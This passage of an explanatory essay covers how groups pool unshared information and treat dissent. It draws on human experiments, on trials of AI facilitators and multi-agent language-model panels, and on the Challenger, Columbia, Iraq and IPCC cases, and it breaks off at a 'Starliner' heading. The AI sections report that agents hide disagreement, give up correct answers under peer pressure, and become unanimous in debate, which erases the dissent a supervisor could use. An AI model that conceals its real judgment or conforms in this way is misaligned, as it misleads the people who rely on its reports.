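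Brodbeck and colleagues had three-person groups choose a candidate for a professorship, and sorted the groups by their members' actual preferences. No group found the best candidate when all three members began with the same wrong favourite. The success rate was 5% when one member disagreed with the other two, and 50% when all three preferred different candidates. Groups with a lone dissenter discussed for longer than unanimous groups and learned more of one another's unshared facts, whether the dissenter was right or wrong, but they hardly ever made a better decision as a result.

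The 50% is hard to interpret. If three members each favour a different one of three candidates, one member must favour the right candidate, so the groups may have succeeded because of that person rather than the disagreement.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues solved this by adding a fourth candidate. Groups of three students chose a pilot for an airline. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the other three had four good and six bad. Every student saw a sheet on which the best candidate looked worst, with three good points and three bad, while the others had four good and two bad. The students memorised their sheets, wrote down a favourite and then handed everything in. The experimenters used those favourites to form groups that disagreed, with or without a member who preferred the best candidate. The dissent was authentic, meaning that the students believed what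 they were arguing.

All 19 groups that had received the full facts chose the best pilot. The others did much worse, and how much worse depended on where the members had started:

| Members' first preferences | Groups that chose the best pilot | Average discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three prefer the same wrong candidate | 7% | 15 minutes |
| Two prefer one wrong candidate, the third another wrong one | 28% | 24 minutes |
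| All three prefer different wrong candidates | 25% | 27 minutes |
| Two prefer the same wrong candidate, the third the right one | 65% | 23 minutes |
| Two prefer different wrong candidates, the third the right one | 59% | 28 minutes |

Disagreement between people who were all wrong roughly quadrupled the success rate, from 2 of 28 groups to 12 of 46. The samples are small, and a gap this large would turn up about 4% of the time even if dissent had no effect. A lone dissenter helped as much as a three-way split, which contradicts the earlier experiment. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the best pilot stood out more clearly than the best professor had, so a group needed fewer facts to recognise him.

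Video recordings show that unanimous groups mentioned 54% of the facts they held, while groups with dissent mentioned 71%. Members of one unanimous group compared favourites, found that they agreed and stopped without mentioning any facts. Groups with dissent also returned to unshared facts more often, and they talked more about the best pilot even when no member had initially supported him. This extra discussion of him statistically accounted for their better decisions. Making a meeting longer is probably not enough to improve decisions, since several other experiments produced more discussion but not better decisions.

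Unanimous groups mentioned 42% of their unshared facts, and groups with dissent mentioned about 59%. If the five reviewers on the safety panel in the release example mentioned unshared facts at those rates, the chance that a given reviewer ended up seeing the stronger case against release would be 20% without dissent and 46% with it. This is only an illustration, because the rates come from students, not professionals.

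When one member favoured the right pilot, the success rate rose to about 60%. A lone supporter would never win if groups followed their majority, and would win a third of the time if each member had an equal chance of prevailing. The supporters had no better information than anyone else. They seem to have helped by keeping the right pilot under discussion until the others brought out the facts in his favour.

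A lone supporter of the best candidate won over the Dutch board members much less often, in 2 of 16 groups. The instructions may explain much of the difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their students that each of them held facts the others lacked, that one pilot was clearly the best, and that the group's job was to find him. The board members did not know that their sheets differed. A student who has been told this and hears a colleague defend an unpopular candidate has an obvious reason to ask what the colleague knows. Someone who assumes that everyone has read the same sheet will more easily put the disagreement down to taste.

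Another possible explanation is that the students who preferred the right pilot were unusually careful readers or unusually persuasive. Only about one student in ten had that preference after reading a misleading sheet, and the experimenters could not assign it at random.

Panels on AI risk fall between the two experiments, because their members know that they have different expertise but nobody can assure them that their combined facts point clearly to one answer.

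### What dissent costs, and when it is empty

The groups with dissent talked for about 26 minutes on average, 70% longer than the unanimous ones. That is little time to spend on a decision about a release, but a panel with hundreds of judgments to make can't argue about all of them. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite research on natural groups in which dissent led to conflict and weaker cohesion, which makes members more likely to withdraw from the task or the group.

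Dissent may harm the dissenter more than the group. In *Deviation, Rejection, and Communication* (1951), the psychologist Stanley Schachter had student clubs discuss how to treat a juvenile delinquent. Most members wanted leniency. One planted member argued for harsh discipline throughout, and another started out harsh but let the group persuade him. Afterwards members liked the first one least and tended to give him the dullest committee jobs, while they treated the second much like anyone else. This is a problem for Moscovici's advice, because the consistency that gives a minority its influence also makes the group dislike the person. Being disliked matters more on a standing review board, whose members need one another's cooperation on the next case, than among students who never meet again.

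The pilot groups improved because disagreement drew out facts that someone in the room already knew. If everyone has read the same test report and one member objects out of habit, the group can spend another ten minutes on the objection without learning anything. On a panel where nine members share one view, the dissenter may also be the only person who has to give reasons, and the other nine may never mention the weak points they have each noticed in their own case.

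## Experiments on better ways to run a group discussion

A chair can try to draw out those weak points by changing how the meeting runs. Researchers have tried telling members who knows what, hiding members' initial preferences, structuring the discussion, appointing a critic and, most recently, adding an AI facilitator. Most of these methods get people to mention more facts, but fewer improve decisions.

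### Telling members who knows what

When only one person remembers a fact, nobody else can confirm it, and the group tends to drop it. The group might accept the fact without confirmation if it knows that person is an expert on the subject. Stewart and Stasser (1995) tested this idea in *Expert Role Assignment and Information Sampling During Collective Recall and Decision Making*. They had groups of three students discuss candidates and told some groups which member knew most about which candidate. Those groups brought up more of their unshared facts.

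The whole group needs to know who the experts are. In a murder-mystery experiment from the same year, Stasser, Stewart and Wittenbaum found that telling members privately about their own expertise helped much less than announcing it to everyone. A member who knows she holds unique clues still has to get the others to take them seriously.

Announcing expertise takes almost no effort and could matter a lot. In the release example, raising the chance that a reviewer mentions a given fact from 30% to 60% makes a colleague almost six times as likely to see the stronger case against release.

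But a chair can only announce the expertise she knows about. Colleagues will ask the security specialist about security, but probably won't ask her whether the company has ever practised withdrawing a model, even if she knows. Trusting experts can also let mistakes through. Lightle's students couldn't catch mistakes about unshared facts because only one of them had seen each fact, and a panel that defers to its specialists may not even look for such mistakes.

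### Hiding first preferences

Many meetings open with members saying which way they are leaning. In *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences at the start paid less attention to the facts that came up afterwards and were less likely to choose the best option.

This advice partly conflicts with the evidence on dissent. The pilot groups that disagreed shared more of their facts than the unanimous ones, and a disagreement can't prompt a group to share more if nobody has revealed it. A panel can get some of both benefits if members write down their judgments privately, exchange facts and then reveal what they wrote, as they do in different ways under the Delphi method and the IDEA protocol.

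People who hide their preferences from colleagues still form them. Faulmüller's students did far better when they saw all the facts at once than when they had already picked a favourite. So circulating the full documents before anyone forms a view would probably help more than asking people to keep their views to themselves. Panels can't do this if some of the documents are confidential.

### Longer and more structured meetings

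Stasser, Taylor and Hanna (1989) urged half of their groups to review all the relevant facts and to avoid stating their initial preferences. These groups discussed more facts, but most of the extra facts were shared. The sampling formula predicts this when people mention little of what they know. In a group of five, if each member's chance of mentioning a fact they know rises from 5% to 10%, the chance that the group discusses a shared fact rises from 23% to 41%, but the chance for an unshared fact rises only from 5% to 10%.

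Reminding people to share information also does little. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, had 281 groups of five choose a host city for a sporting event in a ten-minute text chat. Some groups first saw a message saying that members might have different information and asking them to encourage everyone to share it. Of those groups, 21% chose the best city, compared with 31% of the groups that saw no message. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign that the reminder helped.

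More elaborate procedures can work. Donovan, in *Development and testing of an intervention to improve group decision-making effectiveness*, combined several techniques and tested them on 44 groups of four students playing the managers of a Hollywood studio. The trained groups mentioned more of the facts that not everyone had been given, and they made better decisions than the others. Statistically, the sharing of one particular member's facts accounted for the improvement, so the procedure may have worked more by drawing out that person than by making the group more open in general.

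### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

If nobody disagrees, a chair can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the emerging view, whatever their own view. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared an authentic dissenter with three versions of this role. The authentic dissenter stimulated more and better ideas than any of them, including an advocate who was known to believe his assigned position. In a related experiment the same year, Nemeth and colleagues found that hearing a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

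Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, studied what further information employees and managers requested in groups once they had a preference. Groups tend to request information that supports the option they prefer. Genuine disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did.

An authentic objection is evidence even before the objector explains it. Suppose a reviewer objects to 60% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. When she objects, the odds that the system is unsafe rise sixfold. A devil's advocate objects to every system, so his objection alone shouldn't change the odds. His arguments can, but listeners who know he would have objected anyway may discount those too.

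If the advocate draws his case from the shared summary, he also adds no unshared facts, although he may prompt someone else to mention one. He can also stop once he has done his duty, whereas a worried person keeps asking.

Role-play still has advantages. An assigned devil's advocate is only doing a job, so he avoids some of the dislike that Schachter's persistent dissenter attracted. Role-play also supplies a dissenter when everyone on a panel agrees, though it would be better to invite someone known to disagree. Experts on AI risk disagree so widely that finding such a person shouldn't be hard.

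### An AI facilitator

Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested whether a large language model could run a discussion better than a group does on its own. They recruited 414 paid participants through the website Prolific and put them into 138 groups of three. Each group chatted by text and chose one of three candidates for a professorship.

Every candidate had ten ratings, each "average", "good" or "exceptional", and the best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings. All three members saw the same four ratings for each candidate, and each member saw two more that the others did not. The exceptional ratings were spread as follows:

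| Who saw the ratings | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the first member | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the second member | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Only the third member | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The first member therefore favoured A at first, the second B and the third C. Members could look at their own sheets throughout, and all had passed a quiz checking that they knew the sheets might differ.

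A third of the groups had no help. In another third, OpenAI's GPT-5 posted messages the whole group could see. In the rest, each member had a private GPT-5 assistant. Whenever someone posted a message, the model scored from 0 to 100 how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, to nudge a quiet member, or to play devil's advocate against a quick agreement. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote that kind of message in fewer than 75 words. It had no information about which candidate was best, and the only ratings it had were those people mentioned in the chat.

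Without help, 15 of 46 groups (32.6%) chose correctly. With the public facilitator, 26 of 46 (56.5%) did, and the figure was the same with private assistants. If the model had no effect, a gap this large between the helped and unhelped groups would appear in about one in a hundred such trials.

The groups with the public facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 of the six unshared ratings for the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in the groups without help. The groups with private assistants averaged 1.9, and their difference from the groups without help could easily be chance, but they spent less of their discussion repeating shared ratings. Both kinds of facilitator also led people to send nearly 60% more messages agreeing on a choice.

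Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct, and paid its members a $1.50 bonus, only if all three voted for the best candidate, so a group that split two to one in favour of that candidate counted as a failure. Groups with a facilitator were much more likely to vote unanimously, so part of the headline gain may have come from winning over one holdout in groups whose majority was already right. A safety panel would gain little from that. If its majority were wrong, a facilitator that produces agreement could do harm by persuading the one member who saw the problem to go along.

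The prompt for the model acting as public facilitator also listed the topics on which each member held private ratings, such as funding for one member and teaching for another. The model could therefore ask the right person about each topic, so the trial was partly a test of telling a group who knows what. On a panel reviewing an AI system, nobody, including the chair, has a list of what each reviewer privately knows.

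The trial can't show which kind of message worked. Nearly everyone with a facilitator saw a summary, and more than half saw a devil's-advocate message, but Córdova and colleagues didn't test each kind separately. They also had to drop 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote. The participants were strangers who typically chatted for less than eight minutes about a question they could settle by counting.

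### Why an earlier trial found no benefit

Alsobay and colleagues, who first released their results in August 2025, had already tried a similar idea with an older model, GPT-4o. The model posted a message every 90 seconds, asking quiet members to contribute and keeping track of pros and cons. Only 23% of groups with this facilitator chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without help and 30% of groups with an untrained human facilitator.

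Groups helped by GPT-4o mentioned about three more of the 30 facts than groups without help, and every member contributed a new fact in 61% of them, compared with 39% of groups without help. Alsobay and colleagues then worked out which city each group would have picked by counting the good and bad points its members mentioned. By that measure, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o had enough information to choose correctly, but only 23% did.

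These two results are hard to explain as chance variation around one effect. The rough 95% range for the facilitator's effect is −23 to +6 percentage points in the earlier trial and +7 to +41 in the later one. The difference could come from the facilitator, since GPT-5 is a better model than GPT-4o and the later facilitator could stay silent when it had nothing useful to add. But the tasks differed too. In the earlier trial, all five members began by favouring the same wrong city, and they had no agreed rule for weighing a friendly population against high humidity. In the later trial, one member began with the right candidate, and everyone knew that the right choice was the candidate with the most exceptional ratings.

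The differences between the tasks probably matter more than the differences between the models. A safety panel whose members all lean towards release, and who have no formula for weighing what they hear, looks more like the groups in the earlier trial. An AI facilitator could still help such a panel collect its members' facts, but there is little reason yet to expect it to improve the decision.

### Can panels of AI models do better?

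Companies and researchers also build panels made up only of AI models, which researchers call agents. Agents don't tire or worry about their careers, so they might be expected to share facts more freely than people do. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks, to test this.

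In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. All of them know that a bridge leads to West City, that a tunnel leads to East Town, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. The bridge and the tunnel look safe until the agents combine these facts. North Hill, which also has a driveway, is then the only good choice.

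Li and colleagues ran 15 models on the benchmark. Groups of agents averaged 30.1% after discussion, while single agents that had all the facts averaged 80.7%. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67%, and GPT-5-Nano did not improve after discussion. On three of the tasks, human groups reached 38.5% and GPT-4.1 groups reached 23.3%, even though GPT-4.1 did better than people when it had all the facts. In that small comparison, the GPT-4.1 groups were worse than people at pooling information.

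The benchmark is somewhat biased against AI panels. GPT-4.1 wrote most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those that the model usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. This selection partly explains the gap between 30% and 81%. The gap still needs explaining, because the agents were free to tell one another everything.

Li and colleagues located the failure by changing how the agents talked, on 18 of the tasks:

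| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary discussion | 4% | 17% |
| One agent summarises the facts every round | 24% | 71% |
| Agents swap facts and doubts about the favourite, then vote | 80% | 73% |
| Every agent reveals all its facts at the start | 93% | 98% |

Once the agents had the facts, they used them almost perfectly, unlike people. Alsobay's groups often shared enough facts to identify the right city and still chose the wrong one, and most of Faulmüller's students stuck to a first choice that the full evidence contradicted. So forced disclosure may almost completely fix the decisions of these AI panels but only partly fix those of human panels.

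Several plausible remedies failed or had mixed results. Letting GPT-4.1 agents talk for 20 rounds instead of 15 lowered their accuracy from 23% to 13%, and telling them to share everything raised it only from 23% to 47%. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. A devil's advocate can help a group that agrees too soon but disrupt one that is already pooling its facts well.

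### Newer models and better protocols

The models in those tests date from 2025, and newer ones still struggle when nobody manages the conversation. *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on HiddenBench, and they averaged 26% when agents spoke in a fixed order. The researchers then added a controller, a program that tracks how confident the agents are, how much they disagree and whether anyone has said anything new. It uses this to choose what to ask for next and which agent to ask. For a challenge to the leading answer, it picks the agent that disagrees most, and for new evidence, it picks the one that has spoken least.

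The best version of the controller raised the average to 83%, above the 70% that single agents scored when given every fact. DeepSeek-v4-Pro rose from 43% to 100%. The controller's scores all look like fractions of 45, so it probably ran on fewer tasks than the 65 used for the baseline, but that could hardly account for a 57-point gap. Asking a quiet agent for its facts helped most, while asking for challenges helped only modestly.

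Other results vary widely between models. *CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5 agents all voted for the right candidate in a hidden-profile task and Claude 4.6 Sonnet agents never did. Giving agents advice from theories of human teamwork lowered their accuracy in several cases, twice from 100% to zero, and the agents sometimes treated the advice as a reason to be polite. The scores are multiples of a third, which suggests that each is based on three votes, so they are weak evidence of which model is better.

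### Whether AI agents give up a correct answer

Like Asch's subjects, a lone AI agent with the right answer may drop it when the rest of the panel disagrees. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked agents to complete statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is". Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer. The share of agents that abandoned a correct answer was 8% for Qwen3.5-4B, 25% for Gemma-4-E4B, 39% for Qwen3.6-27B and 90% for Llama-3.1-8B. These are small models, and the Llama agents saw the conversation in a different format, so the ranking matters less than the spread.

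The wording of the record mattered as much as the choice of model. When Ni and Zou replaced the agent's own earlier answer with "(answer submitted)", the share of Qwen3.5-4B agents that gave in rose from 8% to 89%. In the internal activity of many agents that had switched to the wrong capital, Ni and Zou still found a trace of the right country, which nobody had mentioned. They call this a represented premise, not a belief, but it means that agreement in a transcript can overstate how far a panel agrees.

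Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, worked out when a correct minority can recover. Take a team in which almost every agent is wrong. An agent that disagrees with the majority hides its answer with probability *c*, and if it does so, it adopts the majority's answer as its own with probability *a*. If it speaks up, agents reconsider, and γ is the rate at which that moves them from wrong to right, minus the rate at which it moves them from right to wrong. Each round multiplies the number of agents with the right answer by

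1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)γ.

The minority grows only if this exceeds 1, which requires *c* to be below γ/(γ + *a*). With γ at 0.6 and *a* at 0.5, the team recovers if agents hide their dissent less than 55% of the time. If *a* is 0.9, because agents nearly always come to accept what they have said, the limit falls to 40%.

Mansuri and colleagues estimated these rates for nine models by privately asking each agent for its own answer after every round. Discussion helped less the further a team was above its limit, as the formula predicts. This held on both their own hidden-profile task and HiddenBench, though the pattern was unclear on one of the four benchmarks. Agents hid disagreement less when told to answer honestly and more when told to value cohesion. When the researchers forced agents to hide every disagreement, discussion gave almost no benefit.

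Models that reason step by step before answering hid their disagreement less often, but they gained less from discussion. They adopted the majority's answer more readily and mostly shared evidence for the option they already favoured. Teams did better with the reasoning switched off, so a panel can perform worse even when its members are stronger thinkers individually.

### What debate does to the record

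Debate among AI agents often adds little accuracy. *Minority Sentinel*, a 2026 paper on when to overturn a majority of AI agents, cites research by Choi and colleagues that found no significant difference between debating and independent agents when both used the same rule for combining answers.

 

Debate does produce agreement. Shu (2026), in *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, had seven AI models, each from a different company, judge whether pieces of computer code were correct, first separately and then over three rounds in which each saw the others' verdicts and reasons. On the 291 pieces of code that all seven judged in every round, the panel was unanimous 39.5% of the time before the debate and 95.2% after one round. Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Of the verdicts that changed, 96.3% moved towards the majority.

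Shu's control experiments suggest that most of the jump in unanimity came from the models reconsidering their answers, not from conformity. Asking the models to look again, without showing them any verdicts, produced about 80% of the jump. Showing them the verdicts without the reasons brought this to about 92%, so the arguments made in the debate added very little.

Before the debate, at least one model had dissented on two-thirds of the cases the panel got wrong, so a supervisor could have used disagreement to decide which verdicts to check. After three rounds of debate, every wrong verdict was unanimous. Shu left out more than half of the original 600 pieces of code because at least one model gave an unreadable answer. The omitted pieces were disproportionately the contested ones, so the figures describe the easier cases.

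Shu recommends running any outside check before the judges see one another's verdicts. A human panel could take the same precaution with little effort. If members write down their judgments before the meeting and the chair keeps them, a reader can later see that one of the nine people who signed a unanimous report objected at first.

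## What happened to dissenters in spaceflight, intelligence and climate panels

After an accident, official investigators can often recover objections that the final paperwork omits, because they can question everyone involved and read their messages. They did this after two space shuttle accidents and after the intelligence failure that preceded the Iraq war. The dispute about sea-level forecasts involved no accident. Scientists published what they knew, but the numbers people quoted still did not reflect it.

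### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas had escaped through it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported later that year that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had opposed the launch the night before, and that the officials who made the final decision did not know about their opposition.

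After a 1985 flight damaged an O-ring that served as a backup seal, NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, placed a formal constraint on later launches and then waived it for six launches in a row. Neither Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle program, nor Jesse Moore, who gave the final order to launch Challenger, knew about the constraint or the waivers.

On 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah learned that the temperature at launch would be about 26°F (−3°C). On a conference call that evening, Thiokol recommended waiting until the O-rings reached 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that nobody in the room at Thiokol had spoken in favour of launching, so there was no lone dissenter at this point.

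NASA manager George Hardy said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against Thiokol's advice. Mulloy, another NASA manager, complained that a 53-degree limit might delay the launch until April. Thiokol then asked for five minutes to talk privately, but the discussion lasted thirty.

During the break, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued their case again with a sketch and photographs of soot, and each stopped when he felt nobody was listening. In Boisjoly's account, published by the Online Ethics Center, the managers gave them both cold stares. Four managers then made the decision among themselves. The most senior told Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. When the call resumed, Thiokol recommended launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed,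 and nobody spoke.

Boisjoly's silence was public compliance, since he still thought the launch was a mistake. He testified that he had had his say and that managers had the right to decide. A chair will probably hear no objections if they ask for them just after the objectors have lost the argument.

Senior managers then heard little or nothing of the objection. Around 11:30 p.m., Mulloy telephoned Aldrich about rough seas where ships were waiting to recover the boosters. He didn't mention the O-rings, because he thought his own level of management had resolved the issue. At 5 a.m., the director of NASA's Marshall center, William Lucas, heard that Thiokol had raised a concern and that everyone now agreed there was no problem. After the accident, Lucas told reporters that he did not consider the process flawed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Officials Defend Methods, Score Engineers*.

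The engineers' case looked weaker that night than it does now. Boisjoly admitted that he couldn't quantify his concern, and someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a flight at 75°F. But the people on the call mainly compared flights that had suffered damage. Another chapter of the Commission's report compares all 24 earlier flights and shows that O-rings had heat damage on every launch below 61°F but on only four of the 21 warmer ones.

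Lund testified that he and his colleagues had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, instead of showing, as they normally had to, that it was ready to fly. This matters because, under the threshold *C*/(*C* + *L*), if losing a shuttle and its crew is a thousand times as bad as waiting for a warmer day, a 0.1% chance that the engineers were right was enough to justify waiting.

### The photographs nobody took of Columbia

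In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam hit the space shuttle Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Engineers spotted the strike on film the next day, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), NASA staff made three requests for pictures of the wing in orbit, and there were at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. The pictures mattered because the engineers had no reliable way to estimate the damage. Their computer model, Crater, had been checked only against debris of up to three cubic inches, and the foam was about 400 times larger. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the wing's protective tiles. The engineers discounted this result, partly because the model had overestimated damage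 from small pieces, and managers never received a full account of these assumptions.

Rodney Rocha, NASA's chief engineer for the shuttle's heat protection, e-mailed a manager on the fourth day to ask whether the crew would inspect the wing, and never got an answer. CBS News reported that the mission manager, Linda Ham, did not know about the three requests for pictures. She said she had asked who wanted them and nobody had come forward. Rocha apparently didn't tell her, and he later told reporters that he regretted not speaking up.

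Ham had also told a meeting on 21 January that there was not much anyone could do about damage during the flight. People have little reason to look for bad news if they think they can't act on it. After the accident, engineers worked out that a second shuttle might have rescued the crew if NASA had recognised the damage early enough.

Managers also relied on a colleague, Calvin Schomburg, whom they regarded as an expert on heat protection and whose e-mail played down the danger. The Board noted that he was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, which the foam may have hit. In the experiments on assigned expertise, telling a group who its experts were helped it use their knowledge, but here managers treated Schomburg's expertise as broader than it was.

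### The State Department's dissent on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies prepared a joint estimate of Iraq's weapons. In the estimate's *Key Judgments* (2002), the majority concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme and would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade. Most agencies regarded Iraq's purchases of high-strength aluminium tubes as compelling evidence, because Iraq could use them in centrifuges that enrich uranium.

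Three agencies put disagreements in writing. Investigators later found that Iraq had abandoned its nuclear programme in 1991 and had probably wanted the tubes for rockets, according to the WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the work of a presidential commission on the intelligence failure. The dissenters still had mixed records:

| Agency | What it disputed | Where it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State Department's intelligence bureau | That the evidence showed a full nuclear programme, and that the tubes were for centrifuges | It thought Iraq was making at least a limited nuclear effort |
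| Department of Energy | That the tubes were for centrifuges | It agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme |
| Air Force intelligence | That Iraq was designing drones mainly to spread chemical or biological agents | It recorded no dissent on the nuclear programme |

The key judgments also wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and none of the three recorded a dissent there. A panel that had trusted the State Department's bureau on everything would have made fewer mistakes, but still some.

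The majority had access to the facts about the tubes. The WMD Commission notes that they were made of the same material and had exactly the same dimensions as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts who believed the tubes were for centrifuges treated Iraq's claim that they were for rockets as a cover story. They also drew confidence from the Army's specialists in conventional weapons, who judged the tubes a poor choice for rockets. The Department of Energy's nuclear specialists judged them a poor choice for centrifuges. Each group doubted the use it knew best without ruling it out, and the Army's doubts proved mistaken.

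Past errors help to explain why the majority was so suspicious. In late 1990, the agencies estimated that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s, but after the Gulf War they discovered that it had been much closer than they thought. By 2002, some analysts feared repeating the mistake, and in effect they wanted proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Unlike the Challenger engineers, who had to prove danger, the sceptics on Iraq had to prove its absence. A lone dissenter warning that Iraq was closer to a bomb than the agencies believed would have been right in 1990 but wrong in 2002.

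The President's summary of the estimate included the bureau's view, and the CIA told senior officials that the agencies disagreed about the tubes. The Carnegie Endowment (2004) found that the unclassified version, released to the public in the same month as the classified one, left out these agencies' dissents and used phrases such as "most analysts assess." An Australian Parliament appendix marks the words missing from the public version. In July 2003, four months after the invasion, the White House released excerpts from the classified estimate that included the bureau's dissent.

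Some information never reached officials. Nearly all the intelligence on Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons plants came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Serious doubts about him circulated within the agencies after the estimate came out, but nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove doubtful material from his upcoming speech to the United Nations.

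### The ice sheets missing from a sea-level forecast

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, projected in 2007 that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out future rapid changes in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea. Glaciologists had recently seen some glaciers speed up, but the models of the time could not reproduce this, and the panel's scientists judged that they could not estimate the effect from the published literature.

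The IPCC's summary disclosed that its sea-level range left out possible increases in ice flow, the process that worried some specialists most. It added that the top of the range would be 10 to 20 centimetres higher if ice flow increased in step with temperature, and that larger values were possible. But a reader who remembered only the range would take 59 centimetres as something close to an upper limit.

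In "The Limits of Consensus" (*Science*, 2007), Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued that the search for consensus in climate assessments fixes expected outcomes in policymakers' minds, when policymakers also need to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus may exclude or play down. Among other changes, they wanted assessments to describe the range of views among their authors, including disagreements.

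The argument in the IPCC's defence is that inventing a number would also have misled readers. Several scientists who wrote the report replied in *Science* that they had been open about the uncertainty. Their reply seems a fair defence of their honesty but a weaker defence of how they presented the results, because people repeat numbers more readily than caveats.

Jessica O'Reilly, Naomi Oreskes and Oppenheimer later interviewed participants and studied the drafts. They concluded in *The Rapid Disintegration of Projections* (2012) that the estimate for West Antarctica was missing partly because of new evidence and partly because of how the IPCC had chosen its authors and divided them into writing groups. So the way a panel is organised can remove a minority view without anyone arguing against it.

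The IPCC has since changed how it presents this risk. Its 2021 summary for policymakers gives a likely range for sea level rise by 2100 that reaches about one metre under very high emissions, and adds that a rise approaching two metres cannot be ruled out. The IPCC included the higher figure despite having low confidence in it, and labelled it as low confidence.

### Formal procedures for dissent

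NASA now has a written procedure for dissenters. Its *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines formal dissent as a substantive disagreement with a decision that someone thinks is against NASA's best interests and important enough for higher management to review. Officials called technical authorities, who cover engineering, safety and health, guide the objection up the hierarchy, as far as the head of the agency if necessary.

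NASA's dissent procedure is meant for serious objections. An earlier training document, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, required a sound rationale and excluded milder disagreements such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The dissenter also had to ask explicitly for a record and a decision. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, the process is supposed to give decision-makers timely access to all relevant facts and concerns.

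A procedure like this might have helped Boisjoly by giving Thiokol's objection a route to Aldrich that did not depend on Mulloy's judgment. It would have helped Rocha less unless he had been willing to start it, and someone who finds it hard to speak up in a meeting may find it harder to file a formal challenge to a manager's decision.

A formal dissent at NASA can go no higher than the head of the agency. In July 2025, NASA employees wrote to the interim administrator, Sean Duffy, to object to cuts and other changes, and described him as the final step in the chain. More than 280 current and former staff supported the letter, which FLYING (2025) described as a formal dissent from changes dictated by the White House. The employees were asking Duffy to rule on the policies of the government that had appointed him.

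The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a similar process, called a differing professional opinion. An employee submits a written objection, and a small panel reviews it, with one member chosen from names the employee suggests. A senior manager then decides, and the employee can appeal. In 2013, Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the process to argue that the plant should shut down until its operator showed that the plant could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The agency rejected his argument in 2014. No large earthquake has tested the plant since, but such earthquakes are rare, so a few years without one is little evidence about the risk.

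American intelligence agencies print dissents beside the majority view, and now sometimes make both public. In their 2021 assessment of the origins of COVID-19, four agencies and the National Intelligence Council leaned, with low confidence, towards natural exposure to an infected animal. One agency leaned, with moderate confidence, towards a laboratory incident, and three could not reach a judgment. Readers can see that the lone dissenting agency was more confident than the agencies it disagreed with.

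After the surprise attack that began the 1973 war, Israel's military intelligence service created a small unit to challenge its analysts' conclusions. The unit writes papers arguing for other interpretations and can send them directly to senior decision-makers. This makes it more independent than an appointed critic in a meeting usually is, though readers may discount its warnings as they would those of any devil's advocate. Israeli media reported that the unit's head had warned about Hamas in the weeks before the attack of 7 October 2023, which still surprised the country.

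Good evaluations of these procedures are scarce. NASA's training document mentions numerous cases in which a dissenting opinion led to improvements, but successes alone don't show how many dissents were mistaken or how many people decided not to file one.

### Starliner

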